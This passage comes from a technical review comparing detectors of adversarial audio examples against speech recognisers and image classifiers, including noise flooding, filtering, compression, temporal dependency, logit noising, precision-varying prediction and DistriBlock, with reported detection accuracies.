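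On the transformers, a different threshold would not have reduced false alarms much without missing many more attacks. On the English one, flooding caught 99 of the 100 Carlini and Wagner examples and flagged nine benign clips. Its AUROC of 0.910 is barely above the minimum that these counts allow, so the nine clips scored as more suspicious than about 90% of the attacks. A threshold that cleared five of those clips would catch at most 18 attacks. Some ordinary speech is apparently less stable than a typical adversarial example.

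Much of the difficulty in detecting untargeted attacks arose because a threshold set on one attack did not always suit another. Pizarro and colleagues set the threshold using Carlini and Wagner's attack and applied it to all the others. On the English transformer, it caught only 4% of PGD examples, although the AUROC for the same test was 0.859. Most PGD examples were less stable than most benign clips, but more stable than the examples used to set the threshold. On two other recognisers, the same procedure caught every PGD example.

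### Noisy speech

Noise flooding detected Carlini and Wagner's attack more accurately after Pizarro and colleagues added recorded noise and room echo to the benign clips, even though background noise ought to make benign speech less stable and so harder to tell from an attack. The noise and echo raised the recognisers' word error rates from 3–16% to 6–32%. Flooding's mean AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.948, with an increase on all seven recognisers, while the AUROC of the other detectors in the comparison fell.

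Pizarro and colleagues do not discuss this result. One possible reason is that a given amount of random noise changes a noisy recording less than a clean one. At the fixed threshold, however, flooding still falsely flagged more noisy clips than clean ones on four of the seven recognisers. The AUROC could still rise because fewer of the noisy clips were among the most suspicious.

### Twelve English models, including Whisper

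Pizarro and colleagues tested noise flooding again in *Precision-Varying Prediction*, where their own detector compares transcripts made at different levels of numerical precision. They used twelve models that transcribed English audiobooks. These were four designs, each trained in three numerical formats, so the experiment is closer to four tests than to twelve. For each model, they used 200 benign clips and 200 adversarial ones, half made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and half with a psychoacoustic attack.

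Noise flooding had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.91 on the three Whisper models, 0.87 to 0.89 on those based on wav2vec 2.0, and 0.89 to 0.91 on the transformers. These values are close to the earlier 0.90 for targeted attacks, so the premise still holds for a widely used modern recogniser, at least when the attack is targeted and not designed to evade the detector. The comparison included no untargeted attacks, so it cannot help explain the poor result on the genetic attack.

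The exception was an older design that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, on which flooding scored only 0.70 to 0.73. This is puzzling because in the *DistriBlock* experiment, flooding scored 0.874 against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.887 against the psychoacoustic one on a recogniser of much the same design, trained on the same English dataset. With 100 or 200 clips on each side, sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.15 or more.

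The method used to classify clips from their flooding scores may have contributed. In the later experiment, Pizarro and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each detector's scores on benign speech and measured how far a new clip deviated from it. If they counted deviations in both directions, a benign clip that withstood an unusual amount of noise would have looked as suspicious as one that changed under very little. Rajaratnam and Kalita flagged only low scores, consistent with the premise that adversarial clips change under less noise than benign ones.

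### How far to trust the retests

Both retests come from researchers proposing a rival detector. Matías Pizarro and Asja Fischer worked on both, and all the authors were at Ruhr University Bochum except one at the Technical University of Berlin. Researchers usually tune their own method more than the baselines, so these figures may understate flooding's accuracy.

The published results look mixed, however. In the later experiment, flooding had a higher AUROC than the researchers' own precision-based detector on all the transformer and Whisper models, which made up six of the twelve models. The gap was large on the transformers, where flooding scored 0.89 to 0.91 and the precision-based detector scored 0.75 to 0.78.

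A bigger problem is that neither paper gives the settings used for flooding. Pizarro and colleagues do not report the step size, the maximum noise level or the frequency band, all of which affect the score. The later experiment evidently used a single flooding score per clip, not the five-band ensemble. This probably weakened detection only slightly, since the best ensemble in the original test added only 0.012 to the F1 score.

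The samples are also small. With 100 benign and 100 adversarial clips, an AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about ±0.045, and one near 0.6 has a margin of about ±0.08, so a score of 0.59 for any single recogniser is hard to distinguish from chance. The average over seven recognisers is more reliable, although some of them shared recordings. The later experiment's 200 adversarial clips per model provide less information than 200 independent clips would, because each psychoacoustic example began as one of the Carlini and Wagner examples.

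### What counts as a flip in a transcript

Pizarro and colleagues do not say in either paper how much a transcript had to change to count as a flip, and the instructions published with the *DistriBlock* code do not describe a script for noise flooding. Their results for flooding on full recognisers therefore depend on a choice that readers cannot check.

The choice of what counts as a flip could matter a great deal. Suppose a certain level of noise has a 5% chance of changing each word of a benign sentence, independently of the others. If any change counts as a flip, a ten-word sentence flips 40% of the time, while a single-word clip flips 5% of the time. Longer sentences would get lower scores just because they contain more words, and many benign recordings would look suspicious.

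Requiring at least half of the words to change protects benign sentences, but it also hides attacks that alter only a few words. If an attack has altered two words out of ten and the noise restores both, the transcripts differ by only 20%, and the detector keeps adding noise. Nearly every word in a planted sentence is false, so when noise disrupts it, most of the transcript changes and it flips under either definition.

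### Why the genetic attack was caught on ten words but not on sentences

Rajaratnam and Kalita did not report an AUROC, but their recall of 93.1% at a false positive rate of 10% means that the AUROC of unfiltered flooding must lie between 0.84 and 0.99. Even the lowest possible value is far above the 0.594 that flooding averaged against the genetic attack on full recognisers. A badly chosen threshold cannot explain the gap, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

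Pizarro and colleagues suggest that the attack is hard to detect because it changes the transcript so little. It produced word error rates of 18% to 44%, compared with 41% to 74% for Kenansville and at least 90% for PGD. Other detectors also performed poorly. The AUROC was 0.550 for temporal dependency, which compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole, and 0.597 for a simple version of DistriBlock. A neural-network version of DistriBlock did best, at 0.694. Since these detectors work so differently and all did badly, the cause is probably the attack rather than a weakness specific to noise flooding.

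Part of the effect comes from attacks that failed. On average, about 15% of the genetic attack's examples had no errors in their transcripts. Pizarro and colleagues seem to have counted these as adversarial, whereas Rajaratnam and Kalita removed their failures. If flooding did no better than chance on the failed examples, excluding them would raise its AUROC only slightly, to about 0.61. The share of failures may be somewhat higher than 15%, because Pizarro and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether it measures errors against the true words or against the recogniser's transcript of the clean clip. If it uses the true words, some of the errors are the recogniser's and not the attacker's, but allowing for this raises the estimate only to about 0.62.

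The amount of damage doesn't fully explain the result either. On the Mandarin transformer, the genetic attack caused a word error rate of 44%, and flooding had an AUROC of 0.613. On the English transformer, Kenansville caused an error rate of 41%, but the AUROC was 0.783. Flooding also did no better on the recognisers that the genetic attack damaged most. Its AUROC was 0.565 on the Italian recogniser, where the attack caused an error rate of 42%, and 0.619 on the English transformer, where the error rate was 18%. These comparisons involve different models and small samples, so they weaken the explanation but do not rule it out.

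Whether the attack is targeted may matter more. Pizarro and colleagues describe the original test as using an untargeted genetic attack, but Rajaratnam and Kalita's attack was targeted, with a chosen wrong word for every clip. Making a model transcribe "yes" as "no" requires a particular alteration, which random noise is likely to disturb. An untargeted attack on a sentence can succeed by garbling whichever words were already easiest to disrupt. The result may then resemble a naturally unclear recording, with a few uncertain words and the rest as stable as before. The results of the *DistriBlock* experiment fit this explanation, with a mean AUROC of about 0.90 for both targeted attacks and no more than 0.82 for any untargeted one.

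Longer sentences probably also make attacks harder to detect. A clear recording of a single word may be far from any decision boundary, so an attack that moves it near a boundary is easy to notice. A benign sentence often already contains an uncertain word, so an attack that makes a few more words uncertain changes the flooding score less.

The published results cannot separate these explanations, because the attack's goal, the kind of model and the definition of a flip all changed together. Testing an untargeted genetic attack on the ten-word classifier would show how much the attacker's goal matters. Testing a targeted one on a full recogniser would help to show how much the length of the output matters, if the researchers stated what they counted as a flip.

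## Detectors that use a fixed number of probes

Most detectors that fix their probes in advance follow the same rule. If x is the recording, f the recogniser and g the alteration that produces the probe, the detector flags x when

d(f(x), f(g(x))) > t,

where d is a distance between two transcripts, usually the word or character error rate, and t is a threshold. Because no probe depends on the result of another, a service can run them all at once. The difficulty lies in choosing g, which has to disturb an attack while leaving ordinary speech alone.

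### Random noise at one level

*Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system* (Dong, Yan and Wang, 2021) describes the detector closest to noise flooding. This detector adds noise only once. It transcribes a recording, adds random noise, transcribes it again and computes a change rate. The change rate is the edit distance between the two transcripts divided by the length of the first, with a maximum of 1. The method runs the model twice.

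The experiments used noise levels from 10 to 500 on DeepSpeech, against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table shows how similar the transcript with added noise was to the one without it, for audiobook recordings (LibriSpeech) and sentences read by speakers from across the United States (TIMIT).

| Noise level | Benign, LibriSpeech | Benign, TIMIT | Adversarial, LibriSpeech | Adversarial, TIMIT |
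|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 96.1% | 81.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 88.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 97.2% | 80.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 87.7% | 29.6% | 0% | 0.4% |

Most of the planted text survived at level 10, but it was gone by level 50, where the benign audiobook transcripts had hardly changed. The TIMIT recordings tolerated much less noise, and at level 500 their benign transcripts were only 30% similar. A level that is harmless for one kind of recording could therefore make benign recordings of another kind look like attacks. Dong and colleagues recommend a level of about 50. They print the same figures for normally distributed noise, but give different values for that noise at level 50 in another comparison. The figures above are therefore probably for the other kind they tested, which they call ordinary random noise.

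They also attacked a keyword classifier with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm. They measured the share of attacks that still produced the attacker's label after noise was added, and the classifier's accuracy on benign clips.

| Noise level | Attacks surviving, ordinary noise | Attacks surviving, normal noise | Benign accuracy, ordinary noise | Benign accuracy, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
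| None | 83.8% | 83.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 42.6% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 22.0% | 11.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| 100 | 10.6% | 4.8% | 94.0% | 92.6% |
| 200 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| 500 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 88.8% | 86.0% |

A single draw of ordinary noise at level 100 removed the attacker's label from about 87% of the clips on which the attack had worked. One flat decision boundary cannot explain this, because noise would then change the label at most 50% of the time. The result fits better with Roth and colleagues' finding that adversarial images sat in narrow pockets surrounded by the original label's region.

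The false alarm rate is harder to work out. Accuracy on benign clips fell by one percentage point at level 100 and by three at level 200, so the noise changed the labels of at least 1% and 3% of benign clips, respectively. It may have changed more, because accuracy doesn't fall when a wrong label changes to the right one or to another wrong one.

### Filters, compression and echo

Random noise covers up an attacker's alteration, whereas a filter can remove part of it. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, observed that psychoacoustic attacks put much of their alteration at high frequencies. Their probe is a filter that computes each output sample yᵢ from the latest three input samples and the previous two output samples:

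yᵢ = c₀xᵢ + c₁xᵢ₋₁ + c₂xᵢ₋₂ + c₃yᵢ₋₁ + c₄yᵢ₋₂.

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the filter averages neighbouring samples and smooths rapid changes. An attacker could learn to work around a filter with fixed weights, so FIRM draws new random weights for every output sample. The score is the word error rate between the recogniser's transcripts of the original and filtered recordings.

Tao and colleagues tested FIRM on DeepSpeech and on Lingvo, the Google recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked. FIRM's AUROC was at least 0.965 in all five combinations of attack and recogniser. It was lowest on Qin and colleagues' attack optimised over simulated rooms, where a filter with fixed weights reached only 0.879. On Carlini and Wagner's attack against DeepSpeech, FIRM's random weights did slightly worse than fixed ones (0.972 compared with 0.991).

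The error rates at particular thresholds are less reassuring, because Tao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each attack. On Lingvo, they flagged clips with a word error rate above 0.90 for two of the attacks but used 0.64 for the room-simulated one. At 0.64, the detector caught 87% of the room-simulated attacks and wrongly flagged 5.7% of benign clips. A defender who does not know which attack to expect would have to use the lower threshold for every clip and accept those false alarms, or miss more of the room-simulated attacks.

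Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, compress the recording and rebuild it. A representation designed for speech should keep what a listener needs and lose much of the attacker's alteration. They compared five probes:

- Downsampling keeps 6,000 samples per second instead of 16,000, then fills in the missing ones by interpolation.
- Quantisation rounds every sample to one of 64 values.
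- Filtering weakens the frequencies far below and far above the recording's typical frequency.
- Mel inversion reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, which does not record the phase of the sound waves, and then estimates a waveform that would produce it.
- Linear predictive coding describes each 25-millisecond stretch by 20 coefficients of a simple model of the vocal tract, then passes random noise through that model to recreate the speech.

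Each probe needs two runs of the recogniser. The score is the character edit distance between the two transcripts, divided by the length of the longer one. Hussain and colleagues used 100 Common Voice clips for each attack. One attack was universal, meaning a single alteration garbles the transcript of almost any recording the attacker adds it to. The table gives the AUROC.

| Probe | Carlini and Wagner | Psychoacoustic | Psychoacoustic with simulated rooms | Universal, untargeted |
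|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Quantisation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Most of these probes work only within a range of settings, because light compression leaves the attack intact and heavy compression damages benign speech. Hussain and colleagues looked for that range using Carlini and Wagner's attack. They found that mel inversion worked with very different numbers of bands, and they think this may be because estimating the phase disturbs the waveform however many bands are used.

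The untargeted attack was the hardest to detect, as it was for noise flooding. At a fixed threshold, accuracy on it was between 83% and 92%. Hussain and colleagues say it is harder to detect because it distorts the original transcript instead of replacing it with a different sentence.

Hussain and colleagues got a perfect score for filtering on the room-simulated attack, while Tao and colleagues got 0.879 with a fixed filter on the same recogniser. The difference may be partly due to the filters, which were not the same. Hussain and colleagues' examples may also have been more fragile, since only 47% of their attempts at this attack succeeded.

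Another kind of probe adds the echo of a simulated room. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (Park, Ji and Kim, 2021) reproduced an earlier detector that combines the recording with measurements of how a room reflects sound and fills the silent passages with random noise. The echo changes the whole waveform, which should disrupt an adversarial alteration fitted closely to the original recording, and the noise disrupts any part of the alteration that falls in the silent passages. With four simulated rooms, the recogniser runs five times, and the detector compares each of the four new transcripts with the original.

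### Transcribing part of the recording

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, cut the recording short without otherwise altering the sound. The recogniser transcribes the first part by itself, for example the first half, and also transcribes the whole recording. The detector compares the first transcript with the corresponding part of the second. For benign speech, the two should be nearly the same, because the words in the first part do not depend much on what follows.

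An attacker alters a recording so that the whole of it is transcribed as a chosen sentence, but half of the altered recording doesn't have to produce half of that sentence. DeepSpeech also processes recordings in both directions, so later audio can influence earlier letters. An attack may unintentionally rely on this influence, and cutting the recording removes it.

Yang and colleagues' method runs the speech recognizer twice, once on a shortened version of the audio, and compares the two transcripts. The score can be the word error rate, the character error rate or the length of their shared prefix. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, they report an AUROC of 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice. The method also detected every example they tried of CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music.

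Later tests disagree about how well temporal dependency works. Tao and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.697 for the same attack and recogniser as the original test. They attribute the gap to the original test's small size, as it used 50 adversarial clips and three target sentences, compared with 1,000 clips and ten targets in theirs. On the room-simulated attack against Lingvo, the AUROC was 0.578, little better than chance. In the *DistriBlock* experiments, however, Pizarro and colleagues measured an average of 0.953 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on seven newer recognisers. Temporal dependency did better than flooding on those clips on average, but slightly worse on untargeted attacks, where it scored 0.742 for PGD and 0.783 for Kenansville.

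These detectors are weaker on short recordings. On clips that averaged 4.6 seconds, Park and colleagues found false positive rates of 1.2% when they cut the recording in half and 0.6% when they kept the first four fifths. On clips that averaged 2.2 seconds, the rates were 23% and 20%. A cut is more likely to damage a large share of a short transcript, and one wrong word out of two is an error rate of 50%. In *Precision-Varying Prediction*, Pizarro and colleagues left out utterances of one or two words, about the length of many voice assistant commands, because the method failed on them completely.

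### Noise inside the recogniser

The probes described so far alter the recording, so the whole recogniser has to run again. Park and colleagues' method, logit noising, instead adds noise to the logits, the raw scores that DeepSpeech's acoustic model gives every token in each frame. It runs the acoustic model once, then adds random noise to the stored logits four times and runs only the decoder on each noisy version. The score is the average character error rate between the four new transcripts and the original.

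The method relies on a difference between adversarial and benign recordings in the gap between the largest and second-largest logit. In 50 adversarial recordings, the gaps clustered around 4 to 6. In 50 benign recordings, they were more spread out and often larger, up to about 10. Park and colleagues suggest that an adversarial recording still has to sound like the original speech, so the logits for the original letters stay close to those for the attacker's letters.

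Noise inverts two logits if it pushes the smaller one above the larger. Suppose the gap is c and the noise on each logit is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two noise values then has standard deviation σ√2, so the chance of an inversion is

P(inversion) = Q(c/(σ√2)),

where Q is again the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the given value. With σ = 3, a gap of 5 inverts 12% of the time and a gap of 10 only 0.9% of the time.

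To choose σ, Park and colleagues averaged this chance over the gaps they had observed, separately for the second-largest logit, the third-largest and so on. If P₁ₖ is the average chance that the k-th largest logit overtakes the largest, their total inversion probability is

1 − (1 − P₁₂)(1 − P₁₃)(1 − P₁₄)…

The formula treats the rival tokens as independent, although they are all compared with the same noisy top logit, so it somewhat overstates the chance of an inversion. But it is only needed to find a σ that separates adversarial recordings from benign ones. At σ = 3, the total was 0.40 and 0.45 for two sets of adversarial recordings and 0.02 and 0.24 for two sets of benign ones. One set of each kind had been played through a loudspeaker. At σ = 5, the adversarial values were 0.71 and 0.75, but the benign values had also risen, to 0.39 and 0.46.

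The detector uses σ = 3 and a character error rate threshold of 60%. On the 200 clips used to choose these settings, it made four errors, three of them false alarms. With σ = 2 and a threshold of 30%, it missed 21% of the attacks, and with σ = 4 and a threshold of 70%, it falsely flagged 16% of the benign clips.

More draws make the result steadier. On 1,000 clips recorded from a loudspeaker, the detector made 13 errors with one draw, 10 with four draws and 4 with eight. Each draw requires only a run of the decoder, but this advantage depends on the recogniser's design. In Whisper, the network uses the tokens it has already produced to compute the scores for the next one, so if noise changes an early token, the network has to recompute everything after it.

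### Changing the numerical precision

Precision-varying prediction changes neither the recording nor the logits. It runs the model in three number formats. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits. FP16 uses 16 bits, which reduces both the range and the accuracy of the numbers. BF16 also uses 16 bits but keeps the range of FP32 and gives up more accuracy. Pizarro and colleagues compare every pair of the resulting transcripts and average the word error rates. For K formats p₁ to p_K, the score is

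D(x) = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ WER(f_pᵢ(x), f_pⱼ(x)), summed over all pairs i < j.

With three formats, there are three pairs. If FP32 and FP16 give the same sentence and BF16 differs from it in half the words, the score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.33.

The AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the twelve English models on a mixture of Carlini and Wagner's attack and a psychoacoustic one. The transformers had the lowest values because of the psychoacoustic attack. Their AUROC was 0.63 or 0.64 on that attack alone and at least 0.85 on Carlini and Wagner's.

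The published error rates explain this. On the transformer trained in FP32, changing the format to BF16 disturbed about 29% of the psychoacoustic examples, and changing it to FP16 disturbed 7%. Most of the planted sentences therefore came out the same in all three formats, so their recordings scored exactly zero, like most benign recordings. If 29% of the attacks score above every benign clip and the other 71% tie with them, the AUROC is 0.29 plus half of 0.71, or about 0.65, close to the measured 0.64. No threshold can separate recordings with the same score, and the defender cannot increase the disturbance as they could with noise.

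In return, the probe has little effect on the transcription of benign speech. Whisper's word error rate on clean audiobooks was between 2.03% and 2.05% in every combination of training and running format. One older convolutional and recurrent model was more sensitive. Its error rate doubled from 2.9% to 5.8% when a version trained in FP16 ran in BF16.

A defender with more resources can run several different recognisers on each recording and compare their transcripts, since an attack built for one rarely works on another. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes this method and reports a detection accuracy of 99.88%, but the defender has to maintain and run all the recognisers.

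### Reading uncertainty from a single run

DistriBlock uses no probe at all. Pizarro and colleagues compute six quantities from the token probabilities in each time step. Three are their median, minimum and maximum. The fourth is the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. It is high when many tokens share the probability. The remaining two measure how much the distribution changes from one time step to the next. Speech changes gradually and the same token often wins several steps in a row, so abrupt changes are suspicious.

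The detector summarises each quantity over the whole recording by its mean, median, minimum or maximum, which gives 24 possible scores. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the values of one score on benign speech and flags a recording whose score is improbable under that distribution, so it needs no adversarial examples for training. Other versions take a vote among several scores or feed them to a small neural network.

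The median probability in each time step, averaged over the recording, was the best score overall. This result surprised Pizarro and colleagues. A plausible explanation is that a confident recogniser assigns almost no probability to the typical token among hundreds or thousands, and when it is less confident, some probability spreads to tokens that would otherwise get none. Average entropy did about as well.

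With this one score, the mean AUROC over seven recognisers was 0.99 for each of the two targeted attacks, and 0.97 when the benign speech was noisy. For untargeted attacks, it was 0.87 for PGD and 0.90 for Kenansville. All these figures are higher than flooding's on the same clips, and the method needs no second run. But it needs the token probabilities, which a company that buys speech recognition as an online service may not receive.

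Pizarro and colleagues later compared DistriBlock with the probing methods on targeted attacks. The ranges cover the three versions of each design, and the figures for temporal dependency leave out the shortest utterances.

| Recogniser | Precision-varying | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 0.91–0.98 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
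| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

Temporal dependency, the oldest of the three methods, slightly outperformed DistriBlock on two of the three Whisper models. The methods also seem to detect partly different signs of an attack. On German recordings, precision-varying prediction had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 and DistriBlock had 0.95 to 0.96, while a detector that used both the precision score and the average entropy reached 0.98 to 0.99.

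### Attacks played through a loudspeaker

All the results so far, apart from some used to tune logit noising, are for audio files fed directly to the recogniser. Park and colleagues also compared five detectors on DeepSpeech using an attack designed to survive playback. They played 500 adversarial clips through a computer speaker in a small room and recorded them with a phone up to half a metre away. They did the same with 500 benign clips so that the detectors could not succeed just by recognising a re-recording. For comparison, the second column of the table gives the accuracy on Carlini and Wagner's attack without playback.

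| Detector | Accuracy, no playback | Accuracy, loudspeaker | Attacks missed, loudspeaker | False alarms, loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 50.7% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Temporal dependency, first half | 92.3% | 67.9% | 58.8% | 5.4% |
| Temporal dependency, first four fifths | 95.8% | 69.1% | 61.2% | 0.6% |
| Simulated echo, four copies | 100% | 93.7% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Logit noising, four draws | 100% | 99.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

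The filter detector made no errors on the files but missed 493 of the 500 attacks in the loudspeaker recordings. This is largely because the attacker, besides simulating rooms, passes the alteration through a band-pass filter while optimising it. The attack can therefore already withstand the kind of disturbance that the detector's filter introduces.

The echo detector caught 89% of the attacks even though the attacker had prepared for echoes too. The detector's copies have a simulated echo on top of the real one, as well as noise in the silences, so they may be distorted more than the attack can tolerate. Logit noising avoids the problem because the attacker can prepare for a room without widening the gaps between logits.

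The comparison probably favours logit noising somewhat. Park and colleagues chose its noise level and threshold partly using 50 examples of the same loudspeaker attack. They report accuracy at only one threshold per detector and no AUROC. The filter raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks with few false alarms, but a better threshold is unlikely to close the whole gap between 51% and 99%. More seriously, the test covers only targeted attacks on one old recogniser in one room.

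The ranking was similar for Metamorph, a second loudspeaker attack, on 16 adversarial recordings published by its creators. The filter missed all 16, the two versions of temporal dependency missed 11 and 9, the echo detector missed 7, and logit noising missed 1. There were only four benign recordings, too few to estimate a false positive rate.

### Probes for newer models

The comparison on Whisper shows that fixed probes still work on a widely used recent recogniser. The amount of noise such a model tolerates limits how strong a probe can be. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) added uniform random noise, the kind that flooding uses, to 1,000 audiobook clips. Noise of up to 2% of full scale, or about ±655 in 16-bit audio, raised the word error rate of a small version of Whisper only from 5.3% to 6.1%. A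 PGD attack with the same limit on each sample raised it to 95.5%. A defender of Whisper can therefore probe with fairly loud noise without losing much accuracy on clean speech, though they did not test how attacked recordings respond to added noise.

They mainly studied neural codecs, which are pairs of networks that compress sound into entries from learned tables and then rebuild it. They placed a codec in front of the recogniser to protect the transcript and did not build a detector, but the same operation could serve as a WaveGuard-type probe. A weaker PGD attack raised Whisper's error rate to 38.5%. Three neural codecs reduced it to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while the older formats MP3 and Opus left it at about 19%. So the neural codecs changed the transcripts of attacked recordings a great deal.

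The result was less clear on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. The attack raised its error rate only to 10.1%, and the neural codecs reduced this to between 5.2% and 6.3%. MP3 and Opus raised it to about 17%, which suggests they would also change many benign transcripts and cause false alarms. Prescott and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so these figures do not show how well a codec would detect an attack that makes the recogniser output a chosen sentence.

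Audio language models, which answer spoken requests directly, may be harder to protect with these probes. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) found that adversarial audio aimed at one such model worked about as well after MP3 compression or added noise. The models' answers are also harder to compare than transcripts, because two answers to the same request can differ in wording even without an attack.

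### One noise level or a search

The flat-boundary formula for noise flooding suggests that a detector can give up the search for a flipping level without losing accuracy. Suppose that attacked clips have a margin of 200 and benign clips a margin of 1,000, and that the step size is 50. A search that flags every clip whose label flips by level 650 needs at most 13 probes. By calculation, it catches 89% of the attacked clips and flags 0.7% of the benign ones. If the detector instead makes 13 separate draws at level 500 and flags every clip that flips at least once, it catches 97% and flags 0.3%. The search does worse because its first few probes use noise too faint to flip anything.

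This holds only if the defender has picked a suitable noise level, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the right level depends on how strong the attacker's alteration is. Against attacks with a margin of 600, the 13 draws at level 500 would catch only 22%, and the search up to level 650 would catch 15%. But a defender who lets each search run until the label flips has a score for every recording, so they can raise the threshold and reclassify old recordings without running the model again. A defender who uses a fixed level has to probe all the old recordings again with louder noise.

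For a keyword classifier, a single probe also gives only a yes or a no, so the defender can trade missed attacks against false alarms only by changing the noise. This is less of a problem for a full recogniser, because the error rate between two transcripts is a graded score. Rajaratnam and Kalita designed flooding for single words, where only the search over noise levels gives such a score. With sentences, a few draws of noise at one level can give a similar score using a small and predictable number of queries, as long as the noise is strong enough to disturb the attack.

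## Detectors that search for the smallest change that alters the output

A defender can run an attack on the incoming recording instead of adding random noise, and measure how many steps the attack takes, or how much it alters the recording, before the output changes. These detectors were originally tested on images. The main speech experiment instead tests whether the search leads back to the word the speaker said.

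### What a gradient step measures

Take a classifier with two labels, "yes" and "no", and let g(x) be its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If the classifier is linear, then g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per audio sample and b is a constant. The label flips where g(x) = 0, and the margin is

|g(x)| / ‖w‖,

which is the output gap divided by the length of the gradient. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is −g(x)w/‖w‖². For example, suppose that a recording has only two samples, that w = (3, 4) and that the gap is 10. The gradient has length 5, so the margin is 2, and changing the samples by −1.2 and −1.6 closes the gap exactly.

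A neural network is not linear, and *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) notes that the exact distance to a deep network's boundary is intractable to compute. The attack in *DeepFool* (2015) estimates the distance by treating the network as linear near the current input. It takes the step that the formula gives, then recalculates and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to each rival label's boundary and steps toward the nearest one.

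Repeating the step matters when the gap grows unevenly. Suppose the input is a single number, x = 3, and the gap is x² − 1, so the boundary is at x = 1 and the margin is 2. The first step gives an estimate of 8/6, or 1.33, which is a third too low. After three steps, the total is 1.99. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that one-step estimates can be much too high or too low, although their averages over many inputs gave results close to those of a slower, more exact search. Accurate averages are little help to a detector, because it has to judge each recording separately.

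A random draw tests only whether one particular disturbance flips the label. In the earlier worked example, a one-second clip with a margin of 200 had a median flooding score of 450, at which the noise has a total length of about 33,000. A change aimed directly at the decision boundary needs a length of only 200. If the boundary is equally sensitive to all 16,000 samples, this change moves each sample by about 1.6 units.

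The directed search requires more access to the model than flooding a keyword classifier, which requires only the output label. A gradient step requires the scores behind the label and, in addition to the ordinary forward run, a backward pass, which works back through the network to calculate how each audio sample affects those scores. DeepFool requires a gradient for every label it considers.

### Counting the steps

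Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, run an existing attack on the suspect input and score the input by the number of iterations before its label changes. A low score suggests an adversarial example. They prefer iterations to seconds because running time varies with how busy the computer is. An attack that makes a single step of fixed size is unsuitable because it takes the same number of iterations for every input.

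Most of their searches use gradients. The basic iterative method (BIM), for example, repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error. They also tried the boundary attack, a black-box search that uses only the model's labels. It starts from an input with a different label and moves towards the suspect input, keeping the different label, until the two are close.

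They classify the scores in two ways. The nearest-neighbour method compares an input's score with those of 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial examples, and takes a majority vote of the 100 closest. The standard-score method needs only benign examples. It calculates

z = (score − benign mean) / benign standard deviation

and flags the input if z is below a threshold. At −1.28, about 10% of benign inputs should fall below it. In the table, MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000. The results use standard scores.

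| Images | Search | Mean steps, adversarial | Mean steps, benign | Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM | 16 | 148 | 122 | 99.8% | Up to 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 14 | 65 | 35 | 93.0% | Up to 26% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 1 | 4 | 2 | 95.2% | 10% |
| ImageNet | Boundary attack | 143 | 451 | 219 | 93.9% | 12% |

The false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is high partly because Zhao and colleagues set that threshold to match a competing detector. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) reran the BIM version with standard scores and found false alarm rates of 12% to 14% on all three image sets. On CIFAR-10, this version caught 99.6% of Carlini and Wagner examples but only 81% of those made by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount along a gradient calculated once.

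The ImageNet row also shows that the score depends on the step size, as it does in noise flooding. If a typical benign photograph's label changes after four steps, the step count can distinguish only a few levels of stability.

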